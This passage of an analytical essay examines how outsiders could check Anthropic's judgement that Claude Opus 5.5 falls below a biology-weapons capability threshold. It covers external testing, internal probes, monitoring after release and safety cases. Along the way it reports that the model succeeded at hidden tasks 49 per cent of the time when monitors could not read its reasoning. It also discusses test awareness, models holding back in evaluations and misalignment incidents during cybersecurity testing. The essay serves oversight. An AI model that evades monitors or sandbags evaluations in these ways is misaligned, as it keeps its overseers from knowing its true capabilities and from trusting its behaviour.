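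In Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic also restricted access to biology research that could be used for harm as well as good. These safeguards should limit the damage if the CB-2 judgement is mistaken, but outsiders would then have to check both the safeguards and the judgement.

### What Anthropic left out, and what outsiders confirmed

Anthropic doesn't say on its Transparency Hub how many experts red-teamed Opus 5.5, how long they worked, how they scored the model, or what result would have put it above CB-2. Some of this may be too sensitive to publish, but the number of experts and the length of the exercise probably aren't.

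The same summary is more specific about automated AI research. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent on an internal test built from engineering problems its staff had solved. It estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 per cent. Outsiders may dispute that estimate, but an auditor could at least compare the score with it.

METR also tested the model's research abilities with five tasks. It had API access for ten business days under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text.

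Anthropic accurately described METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment, but this is weaker than confirmation. METR said it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold or establish the model's alignment. METR's work also concerned AI research, so it doesn't directly support the finding on novel weapons.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design as another external evaluator, but neither the system card's executive summary nor the Transparency Hub cites outside tests in support of the CB-2 finding. Some of the expert red-teamers may have come from outside the company, but taking part in the developer's exercise would not mean they had checked its conclusion.

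The finding may well be right. Two months later, thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2, which had done better than Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's report-writing exercise, was below CB-2. But he too relied on Anthropic's published evidence, so his agreement isn't an independent test.

### More elicitation and a look inside

Outside testers could try to prove Anthropic wrong. If a separate team of biologists got Opus 5.5 to do what the threshold describes, that would refute the CB-2 finding, whatever the company's own experts had concluded. The harder the team tried without success, the more credible the finding would become.

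Opus 5 shows why a second attempt can be useful. Anthropic gave it weaker biology filters than Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi questions the difference because Opus 5 looked marginally better on virology than Mythos 5, Fable's less restricted counterpart. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks. Those could be lasting limits of the model or habits that better instructions would correct. Testers who had not designed the original exercise would be well placed to find out which.

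Outside testers need enough time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio got four and narrowed its work, according to NPR. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. Even with 20 days, outside testers have to trust that they have the right checkpoint and that the model is performing as well as it can.

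Inspecting the model's internals can help with the second of these. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for such inspection because testing only inputs and outputs amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. Tlaie and Farrell expect that inspectors could find harmful abilities wherever the model is used. Apollo Research adds that warning signs are harder for training to hide in a model's internal states than in its answers.

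This is a good reason to look inside the model, but Tlaie and Farrell expect somewhat too much from doing so. Anthropic built probes from contrasting sets of prompts to detect test awareness in Mythos Preview. Such a probe can miss awareness that looks different inside the network in a realistic setting. A positive signal therefore gives investigators something to follow up, but the lack of one may only mean that the probe is poor. Internal states also can't show whether a group of people could turn the model's advice into a working weapon.

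### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a model in real use avoids the risk that test conditions differ from real ones, and real use soon produces far more cases than any test. The earlier calculation still applies, except that a monitor can miss failures. If it catches a share s of them and raises no alarm in n independent uses, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(sn). For example, if a monitor that catches half of all failures raises no alarm in a million independent uses, the failure rate is probably below six in a million.

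It is hard to know s. In tests of whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a hidden task, monitors that could read its reasoning almost always caught it, and Anthropic says its own monitoring also reads the reasoning. On one test, the model succeeded 49 per cent of the time when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning. Anthropic's reassurance therefore depends on the reasoning staying readable and reflecting what the model is doing.

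Incidents can also lead a developer to correct an assessment that tests had supported. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low. It raised the rating to low in August, after it and other developers had disclosed incidents that occurred during cybersecurity testing. This was a sensible response to new evidence, but it came after the behaviour had occurred.

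That delay matters more with weapons. A monitor may detect and block a request for dangerous help, but it can't detect what the person does away from the model. A long period without a known attack would also be weak evidence about CB-2, because few people would try to develop a novel weapon and those who did would hide it. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to report what its monitors detected.

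### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence and assumptions behind each step. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* presents its argument about misalignment as a safety case with eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its list of threats is sufficient. The report also lists four limitations, including the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

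Laying out the argument like this lets critics dispute a particular step. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't detected. It supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received and its tests of their alignment. It says each argument on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

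Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a badly misaligned model. If they fail independently, all three would miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the model recognises and defeats all three checks at once, the chance that all three miss it is at least 10 per cent. An auditor should therefore find out how much the arguments all depend on the model behaving honestly in tests.

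A safety case can't remove the need for trust, because the public report contains redactions and no test can prove that a list of threats is complete. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. That review may catch mistakes, but it can hardly count as independent, since the assessment is about Claude models.

For the CB-2 finding, a useful safety case would start with the claim that Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, can't substitute for the scarce experts a weapons team would need. Anthropic would support that claim with the red-team results and the comparison with Mythos 5.1. It would also state its assumptions that the testers had drawn out the model's best work and that the model hadn't held back. For each of these, it would say what evidence would change its conclusion. A confidential panel could then examine the sensitive records, and outside biologists could start with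 the assumption that looked weakest.
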